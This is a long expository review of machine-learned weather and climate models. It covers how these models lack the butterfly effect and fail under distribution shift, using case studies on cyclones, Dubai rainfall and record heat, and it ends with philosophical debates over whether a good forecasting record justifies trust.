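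### Useful forecasts without the butterfly effect

The missing butterfly effect may matter little to forecasters for now, because errors in current measurements are large enough that the butterfly effect isn't yet the main limit on forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that starting errors of a realistic size grow similarly in learned and physics-based models. They also argue that the missing butterfly effect helps explain why learned models forecast so well.

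They attribute this to coarse training data. ERA5 leaves out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest, and most models train on snapshots of it 6 to 24 hours apart. A network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on larger-scale weather without simulating the storms, so it avoids the fast-growing errors they would introduce.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 256 fast variables and 8 slow ones that stand for large-scale weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data of varying detail. The networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. The network trained on all the variables at every time step showed this growth, much like the true equations, but its forecast errors were about seven times as large.

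They also ran the four Pangu-Weather networks separately. The network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the network with 1-hour steps, small initial differences grew rapidly, which looked more like their growth in the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

Accumulated error could also explain the Pangu-Weather result. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the 1-hour network, and each step adds some error, so accuracy could drop even if finer data did no harm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the 1-hour network produces too much variation at small scales and that its early errors don't necessarily grow where it rains, so they don't claim that it has the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz experiments better separate the two explanations because they also vary the detail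 of the data without changing the length of the step.

The same study includes a test in which networks learn to predict yesterday's weather from today's. Friction and mixing erase information, so small errors grow rapidly when the equations of the atmosphere are run backwards. A network trained on ERA5 still made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that loses less information.

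For forecasts of large-scale weather a few days ahead, this smoother system seems to be an advantage. It becomes a fault when researchers use the model to study predictability itself. For example, a weather service might use the model to estimate how much a new satellite would improve its forecasts. If the satellite made starting errors very small, a model without the butterfly effect would greatly overestimate the improvement. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also worry about forecasts for several weeks ahead, which depend on a realistic spread, and about long climate simulations.

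### Physical terms in training

Changing a model's training objective can improve its physics without making it much less accurate. In 2025 developers added two terms to the objective for the Met Office's FastNet, one for the amount of energy at each scale and one for horizontal gradients. Either term alone could slightly worsen the RMSE, but together they made forecasts sharper and more physically consistent while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

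Other developers build a relation such as hydrostatic balance directly into the network. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that these developers usually check the result with a measure suited to their own design, such as the remaining imbalance in each layer of air. A good score shows that the constraint works, but it is little evidence about anything the constraint doesn't cover. For example, the spring model that runs 10% too fast would still conserve energy exactly if that constraint were built in.

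A more ambitious training objective penalises any departure from the equations of motion, but Lassen and colleagues note that it does so only for states in the training data. During a long forecast, errors accumulate and carry the model away from those states, and the penalty does not guarantee that the model will follow the equations there.

NeuralGCM includes the most physics, because it solves physical equations at every step. It did well on most of the PhysMetrics.Weather measures, but took about six times as much computation to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig found no realistic butterfly effect in it, so it is a real example of a largely consistent model with the wrong error growth. Chen and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid and the filtering of small scales may harm its ensemble version. A coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hassanzadeh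 and colleagues found rapid growth of small errors in PlaSim, a simple physics-based climate model whose data have a resolution of only about 300 km.

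## Whether the model can be trusted in new settings

Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on disturbances whose shapes were not in its training data, but none was an extreme event, and the surrounding climate was the same as in training. A model could pass such tests and still fail in a record heatwave or a warmer world. This general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it.

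A model may be applied to places, event strengths or climates that its training data don't cover. A forest map may include valleys where nobody has measured the trees. A hurricane may grow stronger than any on record. The climate may also warm so much that even an ordinary July day has temperatures and sea ice conditions absent from the training data.

Each kind of shift requires different evidence. Researchers can test a model on unsampled places by keeping whole regions out of training or by measuring at new sites. They can test it on stronger events by removing the strongest ones from the training data and checking whether it still forecasts them. To test it on a changed climate, they have to use colder decades from the past or a physics-based simulation of the future, and the simulation's errors affect the test.

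### Forest maps in central Africa

Map-makers usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide their measured plots at random into, say, ten groups, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has served as the test set. Forest plots a kilometre apart tend to have similar soil, rainfall and logging history, so nearly every test plot has a close neighbour in the training data.

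*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) investigates why large-scale maps of forest biomass disagree strongly although the models behind them have good validation scores. The researchers trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The model scored well in the usual random test, but it had almost no predictive power when they held out whole areas so that the test plots had no near neighbours in the training data.

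Wadoux and colleagues argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that holding out areas has no theoretical basis as a measure of a map's accuracy, and that random cross-validation is also inadequate if the plots are clustered. They recommend probability sampling, in which test sites are chosen at random from the whole map and measured.

Some invented numbers show why both methods can mislead. Suppose a map's typical error is 20 tonnes per hectare near a training plot and 100 tonnes elsewhere:

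| Share of the map near a plot | True average error | Random cross-validation | Whole areas held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | about 20 | about 100 |
| 90% | 28 | about 20 | about 100 |

Random cross-validation greatly overestimates the accuracy of the first map, and holding out areas for testing greatly underestimates the accuracy of the second. Testing at randomly chosen sites would give the correct accuracy for both maps on average, though reaching random sites in a rainforest is expensive.

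The objection is sound for someone who wants one accuracy figure for a finished map, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what the model has learned. The gap between 20 and 100 helps answer that question because it shows that the model does well mainly where it has a nearby plot to copy. Failure in a held-out area still doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut, since the area may have had soils or a climate that no training plot had.

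### The area of applicability

It would help to know in advance where a model's score stops being valid. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area in which its cross-validation error holds on average. They find this area by measuring how far each new place is from the training data. The distance is in the inputs, such as rainfall and temperature, and not in kilometres:

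$$DI = \frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j - x_{ij})^2}$$

Here $x_j$ is input $j$ at the new place, $x_{ij}$ the same input at training point $i$, and $w_j$ the importance of that input to the model. All inputs are on a common scale. The dissimilarity index $DI$ is the smallest distance from the new place to any training point, divided by the mean distance $\bar d$ among the training points. A place is outside the area if its $DI$ is above a threshold set in cross-validation, based on how dissimilar the test points were from the points used to train the model.

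Suppose a biomass model has three training plots and two inputs, rainfall with a weight of 1 and temperature with a weight of 0.5. In scaled units, the plots' rainfall and temperature are (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 1.6). Applying the weights moves the third plot to (0, 0.8). The distances between the plots are then 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.8. When each plot is held out in turn, its nearest neighbour is 0.6, 0.6 or 0.8 away. Dividing these distances by the mean gives indices of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and the threshold is the largest of these, 1.

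| New place (rainfall, temperature) | Nearest plot, weighted distance | Index | Inside the area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.63 | yes |
| (1.8, 0) | 1.2 | 1.5 | no |
| (0, 2.8) | 0.6 | 0.75 | yes |

The second place is 1.2 units wetter than any plot, and the third is 1.2 units warmer. Only the second is outside the model's area of applicability, because the model depends less on temperature. But the third place is close to only one plot, while the first is close to all three. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also reports the number of nearby data points, so a user can see how much data supports a prediction.

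The index detects unfamiliar inputs, but not familiar inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed. Its weights also come from the model, so if the model uses a by-product instead of the cause itself, the index gives the cause little weight. A place where the cause is very different can then look safe.

### Training without strong storms

Gray swans are events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data to test whether a network trained only on weaker storms could forecast them. They used the first version of FourCastNet, which takes much less computation to train than GraphCast, although training one network still took about a week on four chips.

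The study trained 25 networks, five on each of five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One version left out every time at which the sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the hurricane scale. The study then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached about Category 5, defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting states.

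| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Intensified fairly realistically, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data removed, strong storms kept | About as good as with complete data |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
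| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the failure most clearly. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from networks whose training data included strong storms predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms weakened Lee at first, then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. When forecasts started from storms already stronger than any in the training data, these networks weakened them towards intensities found in that data.

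The networks trained without strong storms scored as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones, so these scores did not reveal a problem.

The training data still included low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa, had not been removed. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and their winds are arranged differently around the centre. The networks apparently could not generalize from one type of storm to the other. They could generalize between tropical cyclones in different oceans, which work alike, although the inputs implicitly contain the location. The Atlantic test was easier than the western Pacific one, because the Atlantic accounted for only about 9% of the removed data and the western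 Pacific for about half.

This is strong evidence that FourCastNet doesn't implicitly solve the equations of motion for these storms. The equations don't change at 988 hPa, so the forecasts of a network that solved them should not stop there. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is small and old by current standards.

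### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In April 2024, a storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to a 100 km wide box around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data of current models was 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi also forecast the storm, but with less than 33 mm of rain.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, distinguishes two explanations for these forecasts. A model could predict the extreme rainfall by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. Or it could apply what it had learned from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong, which the paper calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

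To decide between them, the group trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall at 30 mm for similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new version forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai. It still placed the winds and pressure systems correctly, and its global scores hardly changed.

The result shows that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned from other places. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the storm experiment, because it capped the storms' rainfall instead of removing the storms. The altered data taught GraphCast, falsely, that strong moist winds never bring more than 30 mm of rain. Even a network that could have extrapolated from a sound rule for rainfall would probably have unlearned that rule from these data.

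Separate evidence suggests that GraphCast underpredicts the heaviest rain. For the five strongest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included stronger storms. Part of the cause is blurring, which smears out the rain more in longer-range forecasts. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. A low forecast for an extreme event therefore doesn't by itself show that the event was too rare to learn. According to ECMWF, physics-based forecasting also predicted the Dubai storm well, so predicting it didn't require a learned model.

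### Record-breaking heat

Researchers can also use extreme events to test models that are too expensive to retrain. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a land grid point broke that month's record from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many neighbouring points belong to the same heatwave, so there were far fewer separate events.

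A record in one variable serves as a simple sign of a new setting because distances like those in the area of applicability are hard to use with weather models. These models have so many inputs that almost any new state differs from all past ones in some combination of them.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than the high-resolution IFS at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, the IFS did better than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at nearly all lead times, most clearly at short ones. The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the models' forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

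Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, that the comparison between neural networks and the IFS was unfair. A network trained to reduce squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extreme ones. The IFS run is a single possible outcome, so it isn't averaged toward milder values.

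To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose temperatures at some place typically depart from normal by 4 °C, and a physics-based forecast has independent errors of typically 2 °C. The forecast with the smallest squared error then predicts a departure 0.8 times as large as the physics-based forecast does, because $4^2/(4^2+2^2)=0.8$.

| | Physics-based forecast | The same forecast times 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
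| RMSE on all days | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Average error on days 12 °C above normal | 0 | −2.4 °C |
| RMSE on those days | 2.0 °C | 2.9 °C |

Both columns contain the same information, but the second forecast is more accurate overall and less accurate on the records. Its shortfall also grows by 0.2 °C for each further degree of the extreme. The straight line that Zhang and colleagues found can therefore appear even when there is no cap on what the model has learned.

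This explanation is probably incomplete. Picking cases by their outcome can favour forecasts that tend toward extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the IFS with the operational GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. The IFS still had the lower error, whereas in the invented example the milder forecast would have the lower error.

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, both from Google, against the IFS ensemble for land temperatures in 2022. They evaluated forecasts of record heat three days ahead with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS, and GenCast scored 21% better. Statistically correcting the IFS improved its score by only 14%. Between 39% and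 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

The choice of reference data affects this result. The main comparison treated ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the two networks had trained on such analyses. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets often differ on which cases were records. For 2022, ERA5 has about 623,000 record cases and the operational analysis about 796,000, but they share only about 317,000. Measurements from 5,778 stations resolve the disagreement in favour of the learned models, though by a smaller margin than in the main comparison. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the IFS for records at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

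Zhang and colleagues had expected ensemble models to have the same difficulty with records as single forecasts, since both learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues found that, for heat in 2022 at least, the ensemble models did no worse than the physics-based ensemble, but they say this doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation. A local heat record is an easier test than an unprecedented storm. A temperature that is new for London in July is ordinary in Spain, so a network may handle it through translocation, using what it learned from other regions.

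### Newer models and cyclones

Learned models can forecast a cyclone's track well and still underestimate its strongest winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble. For storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than the IFS did in about 90% of 41 cases. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, and the IFS came closer. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these are not rare even when the storm is, so a good track forecast is little evidence that a network can handle an unprecedented storm.

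*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

More suitable training data seem to help with intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as on weather analyses. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. The weak winds in earlier models' forecasts were therefore at least partly due to their training data, in which cyclones are too weak. The result doesn't answer the question of the storm experiment,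 though, because the database contains many very strong cyclones.

### Forecasts from 1955 and 2049

A model that forecasts today's weather well might fail in another climate, even on quiet days. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS without retraining, starting ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting conditions came from the early part of ERA5 for 1955, ECMWF's operational analysis for 2023, and a physics-based simulation for 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 K warmer.

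All three models gave useful forecasts in all three climates. Their temperature errors were similar for 2023 and 2049 and somewhat larger for 1955. The motions that produce weather over a few days apparently change little with a few degrees of warming, or at least what the networks learned about them still applies.

The average temperature was less reassuring:

| Drift in global temperature | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
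|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K in ten days | very little | −0.04 K per day |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K in ten days | very little | about zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 K per day | −0.03 K per day | −0.07 K per day |

AIFS's forecasts drifted warmer in the cold year and cooler in the warm year, so both moved towards the climate of its training data. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, so only the extra 0.04 K per day of cooling in 2049 needs further explanation. GraphCast showed no net temperature change for 2049, but only because it cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by amounts that cancelled. Over land, the cooling in all three models closely resembled the pattern of warming between 2023 and 2049, with the sign reversed.

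Missing inputs explain some of this. All three models cooled the air over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice by 2049. None of them receives sea ice as an input, so they returned the air to the temperatures it had in the past, when ice was present.

A drift of 0.4 K in ten days hardly affects a weather forecast, but it would soon erase the warming in a climate simulation. The test also doesn't show whether a model could produce the warming, because the starting state already contains it. The reference data for 2049 came from a version of the IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast had both been adjusted to IFS data, which may have made that year easier for them. But when Rackow and colleagues repeated the comparison with only simulated years, they again found a strong cold bias only in 2049.

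### Climate emulators and the rise of carbon dioxide

Climate emulators are learned models that simulate decades instead of days. One of them, ACE2, predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, while the researcher supplies the sea surface temperature, sea ice, incoming sunlight and carbon dioxide concentration. The usual test is to supply the observed values for recent decades and compare the simulated warming of the air with the warming in ERA5.

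*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) runs ACE2 from 1980 to 2022. This is an easier test than it sounds, because the model had trained on 27 of those 43 years. It also receives the warming of the sea as an input, and that drives much of the warming of the air. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it.

In a 2026 intercomparison of learned climate models, participants could not use carbon dioxide as an input and had to reproduce the warming trend from sea surface temperature and sea ice alone. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that one version of ACE2, ACE2.1, did not properly reproduce the trend. NeuralGCM captured most of it, but so did two purely learned models, so a model can succeed without NeuralGCM's physical equations.

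ACE2 models that receive carbon dioxide concentration as an input appear to rely on its steady rise more than on sea surface temperature. The concentration has risen almost every year of the record, so it tracks the date, and a network can learn that high values go with warm air without learning how the sea heats the air. Carbon dioxide does warm the planet, but mostly through the ocean, over many years. If its concentration started to fall while the oceans stayed warm, a network with this shortcut might predict cooler air too soon. River-flow networks had a related problem with temperature and sunshine.

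*Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* tests a remedy that hides some inputs during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Combined with removing the global mean, this improved results on climate data from outside the training range. Sea surface temperature causes a weaker form of the same problem as carbon dioxide, because it also rises through the record and a network can use it to infer the approximate year.

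### Inputs that keep their range

Another approach is to change the inputs so that a warmer climate looks familiar to the network. Tom Beucler and colleagues developed it for parameterisations in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), which appeared in its final form in 2024. Their best-known example replaces specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, with relative humidity:

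$$RH = \frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T,p)}$$

Here $q$ is the specific humidity and $q_{\text{sat}}$ is the most vapour that air at temperature $T$ and pressure $p$ can normally hold. Near sea level, $q_{\text{sat}}$ is about 20 grams per kilogram at 25 °C and about 25 at 29 °C, so air at 95% relative humidity contains about 19 grams per kilogram at 25 °C and 24 at 29 °C. A network trained on air no warmer than 25 °C has often received 95% relative humidity as an input, but never a specific humidity of 24 grams per kilogram.

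*Navigating the Noise* explains that the distribution of relative humidity changes very little in warmer climates, and that its values have an upper limit except when air is briefly supersaturated. In tests on stored data, switching to inputs like this helped networks work in climates they had not been trained on. It may also help when the climate stays the same, because errors in a coupled model can push a network's inputs outside their usual range.

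The method turns extrapolation into interpolation, but it works only if the outcome depends on the new input in the same way in both climates. This is plausible for cloud formation, because clouds form when air nears saturation. Nearness to saturation can't be enough to predict the amount of rain, however, since saturated air at 29 °C holds more water that can fall as rain than saturated air at 25 °C. Someone who knows the physics has to choose the input. If a network does well with the new input, it has benefited from a relation that people supplied, so its success is weak evidence that it could have learned such a relation from past data alone.

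### Predicting a failure from the inside

Researchers found the failures above by looking at forecasts. Neither those studies nor the studies of hidden states in GraphCast and Aurora used a model's hidden states to predict how it would do in a new setting and then tested the prediction.

The area of applicability uses some knowledge of the model, namely how important each input is, to predict where the model's score will hold. Brenowitz and colleagues went further by tracing the convection crash to the networks' responses. But they already knew which version had crashed, and did not need to examine the hidden layers.

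In the storm experiment, physical consistency did not predict which networks could forecast Category 5 storms. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the winds and pressures in the FourCastNet forecasts did not satisfy gradient-wind balance, and the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms were no closer to it than the others.

Sun and colleagues used gradients to trace six-hour forecasts of rainfall in Dubai back to their inputs. GraphCast's forecast responded to inputs all around the globe, in the pattern of its mesh, while AIFS's responded to inputs in a band of latitudes. This shows that information from distant places can reach the forecast, but not where in the training data the networks learned about heavy rain, as the group acknowledges. They did not run this analysis on FuXi, the model that underestimated the rain, so nobody knows whether the results would have differed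 from those for the other two models.

The group speculates that GraphCast may give similar storms in different regions similar hidden states. If so, an unprecedented storm in Dubai would have a hidden state close to those of storms in the training data. MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone feature in GraphCast that is active in all the major ocean basins, which fits that idea for a different kind of storm. But GraphCast had trained on strong storms in every basin, so the feature can't show whether the model would work in a basin with no strong storms in its training data.

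The 25 FourCastNet networks would suit a blind trial because their successes and failures are already known. A researcher would receive their hidden states only for ordinary weather and weaker storms, and try to identify which networks can forecast a Category 5 storm. One possible sign is a cyclone feature whose activation levels off as the pressure approaches 988 hPa. If the researcher did no better than chance, recognisable features would be a poor reason to trust a model with a storm it had never seen.

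## Whether accuracy is enough

Nobody has yet predicted a weather model's failure from its hidden states, so anyone who relies on GraphCast or AIFS relies mainly on its forecasting record. Philosophers of science disagree about whether that is enough, partly because people use models for different purposes. A forecaster wants to trust a model's output, while a scientist may want to use the model to understand nature.

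### A good record as grounds for trust

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a well-known case for relying on a method's track record. They wrote about computer simulations in general and started from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity, which means that people cannot follow a process from input to output in the time they have. The problem is older than today's neural networks. Schliesser recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by drawing large numbers of random samples, even though these were inscrutable in practice.

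Durán and Formanek apply reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people are right to trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. The argument also requires that people can find out whether a process is reliable without following its steps. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks of the code and of its results against measurements, agreement between different models, the past successes and failures of similar models, and the judgement of experts. A score on held-out data is only a small part of this evidence. An expert who knew that a convection network responded to moisture above the storms would also judge it differently, so inspecting how a model works can still be useful to a reliabilist.

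Peters (2024) likewise argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency. He argues that common explanation methods help researchers check a classifier's decisions, and so disputes Inkeri Koskinen's claim that explanation methods give researchers no reasons for judging whether a result is valid.

### Daily forecasts and projections for 2100

Reliabilism fits weather forecasting well. Suppose a model has passed $n$ independent tests without a serious failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

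$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Weather on neighbouring days is similar, so suppose only every fifth day counts as an independent test. Ten years of forecasts then give 730 tests, and $p$ is about 0.4%. With a single successful test, $p$ is 95%, so one success provides almost no information. A projection for 2100 has not been tested even once, and cities will have built the drains and sea walls that depend on it long before anyone can check it.

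The 0.4% figure also applies only if future cases resemble the tested ones. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms did well on weaker storms, but those results did not indicate how well they would forecast Category 5 storms.

A reliabilist can reply that climate projection as a method has a track record, even if no projection for 2100 has one. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen matched the warming that followed, once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels and other drivers of climate. This is good evidence for physics-based projections of global temperature, but much weaker evidence for projections of local rainfall.

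Learned climate models are too new to have such a record. Extending the record of physics-based models to them requires assuming that both are the same kind of process. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind any prediction belongs to many kinds at once, some with good records and some with none, and reliabilism alone does not determine which kind matters.

Tapio Schneider, head of the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), which is building a new climate model, accepts black-box models when people can check their predictions before having to act on them. In *Headlines and inside stories* (2026), he gives two examples. Forecasters can check weather models every day, and biologists can compare measured protein structures with those from AlphaFold, which predicts structures without explaining them. But engineers have to size storm drains for rainfall decades ahead, and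 they test an aircraft in flight only after building it. For such cases he wants an "auditable causal chain" from assumptions and data to the outcome, with links that have known limits and that researchers can test separately.

This argument needs the further premise that links which work separately also work together. Experience with physics-based climate models gives some reason to doubt this premise.

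### Knowing which part is responsible

O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge about a model: instrumental understanding (how well it performs), statistical understanding (which inputs its outputs are associated with) and component-level understanding (which parts are responsible). Their example of statistical understanding comes from a network that adds local detail to coarse climate data. Researchers found that it relied mostly on air temperature at several heights to predict temperature near the ground in North America. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that component-level understanding is the strongest basis for trust, because with it developers know what to repair and can better anticipate how the model will behave in other conditions.

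Their main examples come from physics-based models. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues studied atmospheric models whose results implied that the ocean carries heat northwards in part of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should carry heat south, towards the pole. They suspected that clouds were the cause, because models of the time differed widely in how clouds affected radiation. When they recalculated the heat transport using observed cloud effects instead of the models' own, it was towards the pole.

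In a later case, version 2 of the Community Earth System Model warmed too much in response to greenhouse gases, but the standard simulations did not expose the fault. It became clear in 2021, when Jiang Zhu and colleagues simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable, unlike its predecessor. Returning to the older scheme for cloud droplets and ice crystals fixed the problem, and developers then found wrong settings for the number of particles.

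Work on model components can also improve knowledge of the climate. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could not say whether changes in clouds would increase or reduce warming. By 2021 it had high confidence that they would increase it. O'Loughlin and colleagues attribute this partly to better parameterisations of low clouds, including some that represent how cooling at the cloud top stirs the air below.

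The first version of FourCastNet, a machine learning weather model, became unstable in forecasts of about ten days. Its developers traced the fault to the Fourier transform, a step that breaks a map into waves. The transform treats the globe as a flat sheet with joined edges, which causes errors at the poles. When the developers switched to waves suited to a sphere, the model ran stably for up to a year.

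Tom Beucler and colleagues built conservation of energy and water into the layers of a neural network for convection. An unconstrained network was more accurate in the climate it had trained on, but it violated the conservation laws by roughly 20 watts per square metre. In a climate 4 K warmer, the violation grew to about 550 watts per square metre, more than the average sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, and the constrained network was more accurate. But a third network, which was only penalized during training for breaking the laws, also did well in the warmer climate. O'Loughlin and colleagues still prefer the built-in version because they know why it obeys the laws. Knowing this gives them a reason to expect it to conserve energy and water in untested climates, but not to expect it to be accurate in other respects.

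In both cases, though, researchers understood a part that people had written, the Fourier transform or the conservation layer, and nobody had to interpret the millions of learned parameters around it. O'Loughlin and colleagues' remaining example does concern learned parts. David Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that produced trees or doors, and could switch those units off. The cyclone feature in GraphCast is the closest equivalent in a weather model.

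Physics-based models are not fully understood either. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that a climate model's behaviour comes from its modules interacting, so nobody can work it out by adding up what each module does alone. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept this and acknowledge that developers struggle to explain why a model does or doesn't produce the Madden–Julian oscillation, a belt of storms that travels around the tropics over one to two months. In Rediff's *Why Expanding Early Warning Systems Is Crucial For Disaster Mitigation* (2026), Schneider himself says the projections of existing climate models diverge widely because of their small-scale processes. An auditable chain therefore helps scientists locate the uncertainty, but the uncertainty can remain large.

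The ice-age case also suggests that the kinds of understanding depend on one another. Developers found the wrong settings because the model had failed a test in an unusual climate, and they might not have looked at the component otherwise.

### Learning about clouds and rivers from a model

A scientist may want to understand rain as well as predict it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is a bigger obstacle to understanding than the model's opacity. Scientists learn from Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated without knowing how a programmer coded it, so in her view a network's hidden details need not prevent understanding either.

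She compares a network that classifies skin lesions with one that was claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both are opaque, but doctors have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease, and no comparable evidence supports the second network.

The river-flow network that Lees and colleagues studied is closer to the skin example, because hydrologists already know how stored snow feeds a river. For the convection network, outside evidence showed that storms moisten the upper air, which counted against the relation the network had learned. But researchers had to look inside each network, or at least examine its responses, before they knew which relation to check. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make a related objection to Sullivan. They accept her claim for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that using a network to explain why something happens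 requires understanding the network itself better.

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), Suzanne Kawamleh argues that replacing conventional cloud parameterisations with neural networks makes climate predictions less reliable. She reasons that predictions for a changed climate are reliable partly because the model represents the processes that will produce that climate. A conventional parameterisation represents clouds indirectly, through a simplified description of the physics, but a neural network does not represent the processes at all. Her evidence is that such networks often fail in climates they were not trained on. Learned parameterisations trained on present-day conditions still often predict rainfall poorly in warmer climates, as *CERA* (2025) notes.

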